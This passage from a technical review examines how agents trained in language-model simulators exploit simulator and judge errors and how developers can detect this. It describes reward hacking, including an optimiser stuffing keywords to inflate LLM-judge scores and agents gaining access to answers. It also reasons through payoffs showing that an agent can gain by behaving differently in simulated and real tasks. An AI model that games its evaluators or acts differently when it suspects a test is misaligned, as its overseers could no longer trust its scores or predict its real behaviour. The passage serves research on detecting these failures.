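More realistic role-play helped, but still did worse than fine-tuning. Increasing the simulator to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75.0% with fine-tuning and to 63.3% with role-play. WildBench draws its conversations from WildChat, which may favour the fine-tuned simulator, so the study with people is the more important result.

Suh and colleagues blame the gap on a mismatch between simulated and real users. Role-playing models reply predictably, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. If they are right, the assistant learned to serve an unusually easy user and may not have found any trick for exploiting the simulator. The gap was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

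### Persuading the judge

An agent can also raise its reward by changing only how it presents its work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the prompt of a defect-finding agent. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a passage full of them. The judge's scores rose, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before.

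The same work shows why checking a judge on a few examples is not enough. After tuning on 15 directories of code, the judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time, but this fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. An agent that trains with such a judge meets many cases unlike those its developers checked.

This example involved rewriting a prompt, not training an agent in a simulated environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which the simulator added claims of success to its replies, but the simulator was the system being trained. There is less evidence that agents learn to persuade the simulators they practise in. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent could exploit a simulated user's tendency to agree with the agent's errors, but makes this point as background to its method.

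*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence that its agent was not exploiting the simulator's errors. In its experiments, a language model simulator takes an agent's strategy, records the actions involved and scores the outcome within a system of rules. The researchers took 441 pairs of strategies, each pair for the same prompt, in which only one strategy had earned points. They asked the agent's model which strategy would score higher, and it could not reliably identify the right one. They take this as evidence that the agent had found real gaps in the rules and had not simply learned what the simulator tended to score highly.

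The test is not conclusive, because an agent can exploit the simulator's verdict without being able to predict it. Reinforcement learning makes any rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not the model can identify that behaviour when asked. In a separate, more direct check, people judged the actions recorded by the simulator to be a reasonable reading of the strategy in 79 of 92 ratings. In the other 14%, the simulator may have scored something the agent did not propose.

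### Hints that the real system never gives

A simulator can make a task easier by revealing information that the agent would normally have to find. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users tended to give complete information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed direction, whereas people would object. An agent that practised with them would have little reason to ask for missing details or to check whether the customer was satisfied.

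Simulated tools can leak information too. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) trains agents with tools simulated by an 8-billion-parameter model, and argues that false details matter little. An agent looking up the weather in Seattle needs to learn to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the result, and it can learn this even if the temperature is wrong. This agrees with the evidence from fictional search worlds. But the simulator's prompt also contains the user's intent, so if the agent searches for the wrong city, the simulator could still return Seattle's weather, and the agent would get no practice at correcting the mistake.

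*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) checks for such leaks. Its simulator writes error messages to help an agent recover from failed tool calls, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated how well the messages avoided giving away the correct call. The average was 4.88 out of 5 on familiar kinds of task and 4.83 on new ones. These are good scores, but eight of the 200 messages on new tasks could have leaked badly enough to receive the lowest score without bringing the average below 4.83. Training could then reinforce whatever agent behaviour led to those eight messages.

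Agents learn to rely on irrelevant hints when these predict the right action during training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) added superficial cues to questions so that each cue usually appeared when a particular tool was needed. After reinforcement learning, when the cues appeared with questions that did not need the tool, unnecessary use of it rose by up to 39%. This happened only when the agent had already learned to use the tool reliably, so a more competent agent may be more prone to the problem. The experiment used synthetic tasks with deliberately added cues and did not involve a language model simulator. None of these studies traced an agent's failure in a real system to an accidental hint from the simulator that trained it.

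### Errors that change the agent's next action

If some errors matter much more than others, developers can train the simulator to avoid the most important ones. BehR, the measure from the previous section, is meant for this. It scores a simulated reply by how much the reply changes a fixed agent's probability of taking the next recorded action. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced BehR, averages the log probabilities over the action's tokens and rescales the score to between 0 and 1 for training.

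BehR penalises a change in the probability of the right action, whether a simulated page lowers it by omitting the product the agent needs or raises it by making the product too obvious.

Huang and colleagues tested several measures by removing either irrelevant content or the target object from a page. Higher scores mean greater measured similarity between the altered page and the original.

| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Target removed |
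|---|---|---|
| BehR, rescaled | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Agreement between the agent's actions | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Word overlap | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.97 |

BehR and action agreement gave the lower score to the page missing the target, though Huang and colleagues consider only BehR detailed enough to use as a training reward. The other three measures gave the lower score to the page that had lost more text, even though the agent did not need that text.

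Huang and colleagues used GRPO to further train the simulators in *From Word to World*, with BehR as the reward. They trained on 4,321 steps from WebShop, chosen because the original simulator did badly on them, and 6,000 from TextWorld. The fixed agent was Qwen3-8B.

They measured success with a stricter version of the consistency ratio. This ratio is the share of tasks an agent completes in the real environment that also succeed when the researchers replay in that environment the actions the agent took in the simulator. The table shows the results for the Qwen simulators.

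| Agent | WebShop, before | WebShop, after | TextWorld, before | TextWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.483 | 0.678 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The WebShop gains involve few tasks. Qwen3-8B completed only 29 of the 200 real tasks, so its improvement amounts to four tasks, and GPT-5's improvement is about one task. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single result, since the ratio rose in 13 of 16 comparisons and fell in none when Llama simulators are included. But the comparisons use only four simulators, each trained once. A control trained with GRPO to maximise word overlap did worse than the original on WebShop for both Qwen agents, which suggests that the choice of reward mattered.

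The largest WebShop gain in the table was for the model that also served as the fixed agent. When Huang and colleagues used a Ministral or Llama model for the measure instead, Qwen3-8B's ratio was 0.345 or 0.379, little or no better than before. So the simulator may preserve the information one agent uses but omit what another needs.

The most relevant result for training comes from weak agents on TextWorld. With the original simulator, Qwen3-0.6B appeared to complete 85 of 200 tasks that it failed in the real environment. Training the simulator with BehR reduced these false successes to 19, and reduced Qwen3-1.7B's from 69 to 34. This is a large improvement for evaluating agents in the simulator.

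It would help less as a source of rewards. The smaller agent had no genuine successes with either simulator, so every reward would still have gone to a failure. For the larger agent, the share of successes that were false fell only from 92% to 87%. Huang and colleagues did not train agents inside their simulators, so we do not know how much BehR reduces exploitation. The measure also uses recorded actions, but an agent in training may discover an exploit that the recordings do not contain.

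### Whether agents recognise a simulation

An agent that recognises it is in a simulator would use signs of the simulation to choose a different policy. Failure outside the simulator does not by itself show this recognition. The agents in both *LOGIGEN* and Suh and colleagues' study could have applied the same habits everywhere and had more success with the users they trained with.

A simulator's messages can contain signs that the agent is in a simulation. In Naous and colleagues' tests, for example, a detector easily distinguished prompted models' messages from people's. *Spurious Tool Use* shows that reinforcement learning can make an agent's behaviour depend on a superficial cue. But neither result directly shows that agents recognise simulations. A direct test would keep the task and relevant facts the same, vary only the signs of simulation, and measure whether the agent acted differently.

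An agent trained only in a simulator has no reason to learn to distinguish it from the real environment. Suppose a trick succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator and never in the real environment, while doing the task properly succeeds 60% of the time in both. In the simulator alone, the agent does best by always using the trick. If half its training is in the real environment, always using the trick succeeds 45% of the time overall, and always doing the task properly succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that can tell which environment it is in can succeed 75% of the time by using the trick in the simulator and doing the task properly in the real environment.

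Mixed training therefore discourages the trick if the agent cannot recognise the simulator. Otherwise, it rewards the agent for learning to tell simulated tasks from real ones. An agent that learns this still succeeds at 60% of real tasks, but its simulated practice no longer improves its real work, and its simulated test scores no longer predict its real behaviour. These results follow from the rewards in the example, and whether an actual agent would learn the distinction has to be tested.

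### Using real rollouts to correct the simulator

Practice in the real environment can also improve the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber propose a cycle in which the agent acts there, the simulator learns from the results, and the agent then trains in the improved simulator. Their Doom experiment needed only one round, so it did not test whether repeating the cycle stops the agent from exploiting the simulator's errors.

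*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot trained in a simulator that predicts images. In the simulator, the robot learned to move a box without touching it. The researchers ran this faulty policy on the real robot, recorded what happened and used the recordings to correct the simulator. In their examples, the box no longer moved without being touched in the corrected simulator.

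Data from a policy that exploits the simulator is especially useful because it covers situations where the simulator is wrong, which random or expert behaviour might never reach. Collecting such data should also help with a simulated booking system, but running an exploit in the live system could cancel someone's flight. Developers would need a test copy of the real system or a way to undo the actions.

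DreamGym trained the agent in the real environment after training it in simulation. The real training can correct behavior the agent learned from the simulator's errors, even if the simulator is never fixed. This worked well with 5,000 real steps, but the experiment did not measure how much of the benefit came from such corrections.

### Shorter rollouts and more varied simulators

Simulating only a few steps at a time limits how far errors accumulate. If each step has a transition error of at most 1%, the real and simulated distributions overlap by at least 95% after five steps, but the guaranteed overlap falls to 37% after a hundred. A developer can start each short rollout from a recorded real history, so the agent still practises the later parts of long tasks.

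Short rollouts make rewards difficult to assign because they can end before the outcome is known. Five steps into a refund request, it may be unclear whether the agent will resolve it. The training program must then estimate the future reward, and errors in that estimate can mislead the agent too. Short rollouts also do not remove exploits that work in a single step, such as using a date format that only the simulator accepts.

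Training an agent in several simulators can discourage it from exploiting their errors, if the errors differ. Suppose a trick succeeds 90% of the time in one of three simulators and never in the other two, while doing the task properly succeeds 60% of the time in all three. An agent that practises equally in each would succeed only 30% of the time with the trick, so doing the task properly is better. This benefit disappears if all three models share the error, which is likely for a common misconception or a habit acquired in similar training. It also disappears if the agent can identify the simulators, because it can then use the trick only where it works and succeed 70% of the time overall.

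*LOGIGEN* recommends using different models as simulated users, but tested only a higher temperature. As in Ha and Schmidhuber's work, more randomness lowered the training score but improved performance elsewhere. In a text environment, however, a higher temperature may make simulated customers more varied but can also introduce errors, such as a booking system returning the wrong fare.

A penalty for uncertainty discourages the agent from entering situations where the simulator is unreliable. The simplest version changes the training reward from r to r − λu, where u measures how much several simulators disagree and λ sets the size of the penalty. An exploit that works in only one simulator then earns much less reward. But the penalty has no effect on an error that all the simulators make. It can also discourage useful exploration, such as checking a cupboard for a mug, when the simulators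 disagree only because real kitchens differ. Ha and Schmidhuber judged that uncertainty estimates help to some extent but do not fully solve the problem.

### Checking transfer during training

None of these methods makes it safe to rely on the simulated reward, so developers also need to test the agent outside the simulator as it learns. Huang and colleagues recommend replaying its actions in the real environment as the definitive check. If the success rate keeps rising in the simulator but stays flat or falls on replay, the agent is probably learning from the simulator's errors.

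Small tests can miss a decline in the agent's success rate on real tasks. If the true rate is 60%, the rate measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 5-point decline would be hard to distinguish from chance. Developers also need a separate set of tasks for the final evaluation, because choosing the best of many checkpoints on the same tasks favors those that scored well by chance.

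Developers can test an agent with a different simulator as a cheaper check between real tests. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-playing users. The results with people showed the same pattern. In *LOGIGEN*, testing with GPT-4.1 showed the decline that the training rewards had hidden, and the developers could have used those results to stop training after about 600 to 700 steps.

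Impossible tasks can expose some errors without a real environment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that had gained access to the answers. The researchers discovered this because the agents passed a test case that no honest agent could pass. An equivalent test in a simulated shop would be to ask the agent to return a kettle from an order that contains no kettle. If the agent earns a reward for completing the return, either the simulator has invented a kettle or the judge has accepted a false claim.

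## What the agents' behaviour shows about the model's knowledge

An impossible refund can expose a simulator's errors, and an agent's ordinary successes might also show which facts the simulator represents as true. The proposal is to give an agent a goal that depends on some fact, train it in the simulated world until it succeeds, and infer the fact from its behaviour. None of the experiments below tests the whole proposal, but several are relevant to individual steps.

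### Putting out a pan fire

Suppose an agent is told to put out a fire in a frying pan of oil. Water sinks into burning oil, boils at once and throws the oil out of the pan, while a lid cuts off the air. The agent earns a reward if the fire goes out and nobody gets hurt. In the simulator, covering the pan works 80% of the time and pouring water works 10% of the time. After enough practice the agent learns to use the lid, and we infer from this that the lid works better in the simulator.

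Simulating a grease fire tests whether the model applies what it knows about fire safety when nobody has mentioned it. Asking the model how to put out the fire would take far less computation, but would only test whether it can produce the advice. It would probably answer that one should cover the pan and never use water. A model could give this advice and still, as a simulator, let a jug of water put the fire out because the agent's action seemed to imply that it would.

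The experimenter can also choose the actions directly, without training an agent. A hundred rollouts that begin with the lid and a hundred that begin with water would measure each success rate with a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. This method is better whenever the experimenter can list the actions worth trying. An agent is worth training to find long sequences of actions, or actions nobody thought of, such as using a damp towel. Those are also the cases where it is most likely to have found an error in the simulator rather than a fact about fires.

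A single choice gives less information than the measured rates. If the agent has learned well and prefers the lid, then the lid works at least as often as water, but the two rates could be 80% and 10%, or 2% and 1%.

### Recovering probabilities from choices

An agent's choices can reveal the probabilities of different outcomes if it is given the right goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct how its environment responds to actions.

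The theorem assumes a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the current state, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent is a deterministic policy that accepts goals, including sequences of subgoals and choices between sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its regret.

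In the kitchen, the agent might face ten pan fires and have to cover the pan each time. Beforehand, it would choose between the goal that the lid works at most r times and the goal that it works more than r times. One goal would require the agent to start by switching the light on, and the other by switching it off, so its first action would show which it had chosen. The experimenter would repeat the choice for each value of r from 0 to 10.

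| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | More than 7 |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | At most 8 |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | At most 9 |

An optimal agent changes its choice between r = 7 and r = 8. The change marks the median number of successes, which is eight out of ten, so the lid's success rate must be near 80%. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment. The theorem is stated for all such goals, but the proof needs only a small set of them.

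If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if it does so on goals of depth 501, its choices still determine the probability to within 0.10. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. An agent can do well without distinguishing a lid that cracks once in a thousand fires from one that cracks once in ten thousand, so its choices may not show which rate is correct.

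Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices, even if perfect, cannot be used to infer limits on any single transition probability. This applies to the agent that merely prefers the lid to water.

The procedure was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an abstract table of probabilities that involved no language model. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered.

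A language model's simulation fits the assumptions badly. Some states cannot be reached from others, since a kitchen that has burned down cannot be restored. If the state is the whole transcript, the agent never sees the same state twice. The experimenter could define states more loosely, such as "the pan is on fire and the lid is in reach", but the probabilities might then change over the rollout. After nine failures in the text, a simulator may well make the tenth attempt succeed, because stories often follow that pattern. Restarting from the same prompt before each fire would remove the influence of earlier attempts, though the agent would then have to pursue a goal that spans several restarts.

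### Random choices and hidden facts

Language model agents usually choose their actions partly at random and see only part of the state. The original theorem covers neither case, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

For an agent that chooses at random, the experimenter looks for the point where the more probable choice changes. With m trials of the action, the error is at most

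√(2P(1 − P)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

With 50 trials and P = 0.5, this is 0.11 for an optimal agent and 0.18 for δ = 0.4. The result requires δ below one half because an agent can meet the standard of δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about lids. If it flips a coin to choose between the two goals, it succeeds half the time whatever the probabilities are, which is always at least half as often as the best agent.

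Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is deterministic. Suppose the agent must choose between the lid working several times in a row and the lid failing once. At a success rate of 80%, seven successes in a row have a 21% chance and a single failure has a 20% chance, so an optimal agent chooses the seven successes. Eight in a row have a 17% chance, so it chooses the failure instead. These two choices place the success rate between 79.7% and 81.2%.

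The extension to hidden states is limited because its goals refer to the real state, which the agent may never see, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. There is also no time limit, so after its first action the agent can wander at random until the required events occur. It only has to know which goal is more likely to come true. The theorem therefore holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent.

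The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, because an agent that reads the same text whatever happens can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. In most simulations by language models, the reward depends on the transcript, so the goal is in effect for the text to say that the fire is out. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities the agent's choices would reveal in that case.

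### Which model the procedure recovers

An agent's choices can carry information about the agent's own expectations, the simulator's response probabilities, and real fires. The theorem concerns the environment in which the agent is competent, which for an agent trained in a simulator is the simulator. If every simulated lid puts out every fire, a competent agent's choices will reveal a success rate of 100%. The procedure will have worked perfectly, but finding out whether real lids put out every fire requires tests on real fires.

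Richens and colleagues consider a variant in which the agent acts nearly optimally given its own expectations, which may be wrong. The same procedure then recovers those expectations. If the agent ignored its practice in the simulator and relied on what it had read about kitchens, the procedure would recover what it had read. To tell whether the recovered expectations reflect the simulator or the agent's reading, the experimenter has to check whether the agent does well in the simulator.

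This check is difficult because regret is measured against the best possible agent. To know how often that agent would succeed, the experimenter needs the simulator's probabilities, which the procedure was meant to find. Someone who can run the simulator freely could measure them directly. The procedure is more useful to someone who has the agent but not the environment, such as an auditor examining an agent that another company trained in a private simulator. But the auditor would have to trust that the agent is competent.

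The theorem also does not show how the agent reaches its decisions. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves the policy encodes a model of the environment, but not that the agent plans with this model or knows its contents in any deeper sense.

### Separating the sources of a choice

The theorem's guarantee holds for any agent that is competent on the full set of goals, wherever its knowledge came from. In practice, an experimenter usually sees the agent succeed on only a few tasks, and then the source of its knowledge matters. An agent that covers a burning pan may have learned to do so from the simulator's replies. If the agent is a language model, it may instead have learned this in pretraining. The simulator's replies may also follow conventions of writing, such as the hero's plan working at the last moment.

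What an agent learns can also come from the experimenter's prompt. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives the example of a simulated terminal whose instructions specify that only 2 GB of disk space is free and that an installation must fail when the space runs out. If an agent learned there to check the disk before installing anything, that habit would reflect the contents of the prompt.

The controls below are proposals. No study discussed here has run them to find out what a simulator knows.

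| Control | In the pan fire | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Test the agent before training | See whether it already chooses the lid | The choice came from pretraining |
| Use an agent without language pretraining | A small network picks from numbered actions | The simulator's replies were enough to teach the choice |
| Alter the rule | Water puts out burning oil, and lids do nothing | An agent that still uses the lid is following its pretraining |
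| Change the kind of text | Write the fire as an accident report, then as a film scene | Outcomes that differ between the two depend on conventions of writing |
| Use a second simulator | Train another agent with a different developer's model | A choice that changes depends on the particular simulator |

Testing the agent before training takes the least work and should come first. The second control is feasible, since Sasso and colleagues trained a small network inside GPT-4's simulation of a grid, although they were studying whether the network could learn there, not what GPT-4 knew. This control would be harder to run in a simulated kitchen, because the observations are prose. A program could get round this by converting each reply into a few codes, such as "fire out" or "someone hurt".

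Models often revert to familiar rules, so the experimenter should try both actions in the altered kitchen before training. If the lid still works there, an agent that chooses it has learned correctly.

Disagreement between two simulators is more informative than agreement, because two models can share a misconception. A simulator and an agent can also share one, especially if both come from the same model family, as they did in the *Qwen-AgentWorld* experiments.

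### What people write and what is true

A more basic objection is that the simulator has no knowledge of fires for anyone to discover. It learned to predict text that people wrote, and it has no other evidence about fires. On this view, a lid puts out a simulated fire because people write that lids put out fires, and an agent could recover at most a summary of human opinion, adjusted for the kind of document.

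One reply is that predicting text well requires tracking more than what people believe. Suppose a story mentions that a neighbour emptied the fire extinguisher last week, but Dana and everyone else in her kitchen believe it is full. When Dana squeezes the handle, nothing comes out. A model that tracked only their beliefs would predict foam. It is simpler to represent one state of affairs and treat each character's beliefs as departures from it than to learn a separate world for each character.

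An agent's behaviour can show that the model represents facts within a story, which may not be facts about the world. Garlic repels vampires in a vampire story, so an agent trained in one would learn to carry it, and its success would show that the model had identified the genre. The model must represent both real chemistry and vampire lore to predict text, and the prompt influences which one it uses.

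Correct predictions of outcomes that nobody has written down are a stronger reply to the objection that the model only repeats people's opinions. When Qwen-AgentWorld correctly worked out the size of a simulated file, it was unlikely to be repeating anyone's opinion about that file. The objection is also weaker against a simulator fine-tuned on recordings of real systems, because a recording of a booking system contains its actual output rather than a person's view of what booking systems do.

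The objection that the simulated outcomes reflect only human opinion remains strong for pan fires, because most of what a general model has learned about them is advice, news and fiction. To test the objection, an experimenter would need cases where common belief differs from measurement, or measurements made after the model's training data ended. Human opinion alone would not explain simulated outcomes that matched the measurements. If the outcomes matched the common belief instead, the agent would have learned a misconception that the model copied from people, and its success would be evidence of what people think about pan fires.

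### Good routes from an incoherent map

Success on a task can suggest more knowledge than the system has. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections.

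The researchers then reconstructed the street map that each network's directions implied. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The reconstructed maps contained streets with impossible orientations and nonexistent flyovers. When the researchers introduced detours, the networks' route planning broke down. The result shows that a network can perform well on ordinary trips even when its implied map is badly wrong. It doesn't measure what current language models know about Manhattan, because these were small networks trained for one purpose.

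Vafa and colleagues explain that a program can pass a standard test, which checks whether its moves are legal, without keeping track of the board. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They propose two stricter tests. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after histories that lead to the same state. The second checks whether, when two histories lead to different states, the model recognises some continuation, even a long one, that is legal after only one of them.

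The taxi result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem requires competence at goals that depend on every transition probability, and finding short routes is a much narrower skill. A detour also changes the environment, and Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For example, if the smoke always clears at the moment the flames die, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know only when something breaks that pattern, such as someone opening a window and letting the smoke out while the fire still burns.

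In the pan fire example, the experimenter could vary the task after training by removing the lid, moving the agent to another kitchen or starting with the pan already covered. The experimenter could also apply the first of Vafa and colleagues' tests directly to the simulator. Turning off the heat and covering the pan in quick succession should leave the kitchen in the same state whichever is done first, so the simulator should assign the same probabilities to later events in both cases.

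### Correct beliefs and wrong moves

Agents can also do worse than their knowledge allows. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid where the agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model received the whole grid as text at every step. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but still chose that direction.

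To measure such mismatches across 3,194 decisions, the researchers trained small classifiers to read the agent's position and other facts from the model's internal activations. They also inferred from its moves how much the model valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action according to these estimated beliefs and values:

R = maxₐ E[g(next state after a)] − E[g(next state after the chosen action)]

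Here g is the inferred value of a state, and E averages over the agent's possible positions according to the classifier. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. More precise information about the agent's position in the model's activations does not explain the smaller gap, because on states left out of their training, the classifiers read the exact position from the activations 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

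These figures depend on the inferred values, which are rough. With four possible moves, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and the value model predicted unseen moves correctly only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after. The researchers also fitted separate values for the two conditions, so part of the fall in the gap may come from a change in how it was measured.

The model's direct reports are easier to interpret. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to ask for its preferred move and for six facts about the grid. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the reported facts switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct. So when an agent does not use the lid, we cannot conclude that it has not learned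 what lids do, let alone that the simulator treats lids as useless.

An agent's questions can reveal more than its final decision. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models on three tasks to imitate a teacher that gathers information and then decides. On film recommendation, models that copied only the teacher's actions had a success rate of 0.085. Giving them the teacher's questions barely helped, but applying an ideal decision rule to the answers they had collected recovered much of the teacher's success. Training the models to write down their beliefs raised the rate to 0.345. The same training made almost no difference (0.920 against 0.927) on a task where the answers stated the solution.

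An experimenter could require the agent to write down what it believes before it acts. *ABBEL* (2025) describes agents that choose each action from a written summary of their beliefs, without access to the full history. The experimenter could edit the summary to say that water puts out burning oil and see whether the action changes. But an error in one update to the summary carries over to the next, so these agents did worse than agents with the full history. The summary also records the agent's beliefs about the simulated kitchen without showing where they came from.

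### Editing the prompt to find the cause

Changing a model's input gives the most direct evidence of why it behaves as it does. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates this approach. CHIVE searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, it traced a coding error by the model Gemma to misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

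These experiments tested tools that read a model's internal activations. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three such tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the feature caused the behaviour.

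Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simple, and that the tools may do better on complex ones, such as deliberate deception. They still advise treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. This applies to claims about what a model believed, because they usually imply that the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else.

The same reasoning gives a better test of what the simulator knows about pan fires than the agent's choice does. If the simulator represents why water is dangerous on burning oil, water should work when the experimenter replaces the oil with a few sheets of burning paper. If water still makes the simulated fire flare up, the simulator may be following a familiar phrase about pan fires, whatever is in the pan. CHIVE samples 30 responses per prompt, so the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard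 error of about 13 percentage points. That sample is large enough to detect a jump from 10% to 80%, but not a small change.

The experimenter could also ask the model in advance whether the swap would change the outcome. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and both improved substantially, even on a kind of edit they had not been trained on. Nobody has reported trying this with a simulator, but the experimenter could easily check the model's answer by simulating the fire with and without the swap.
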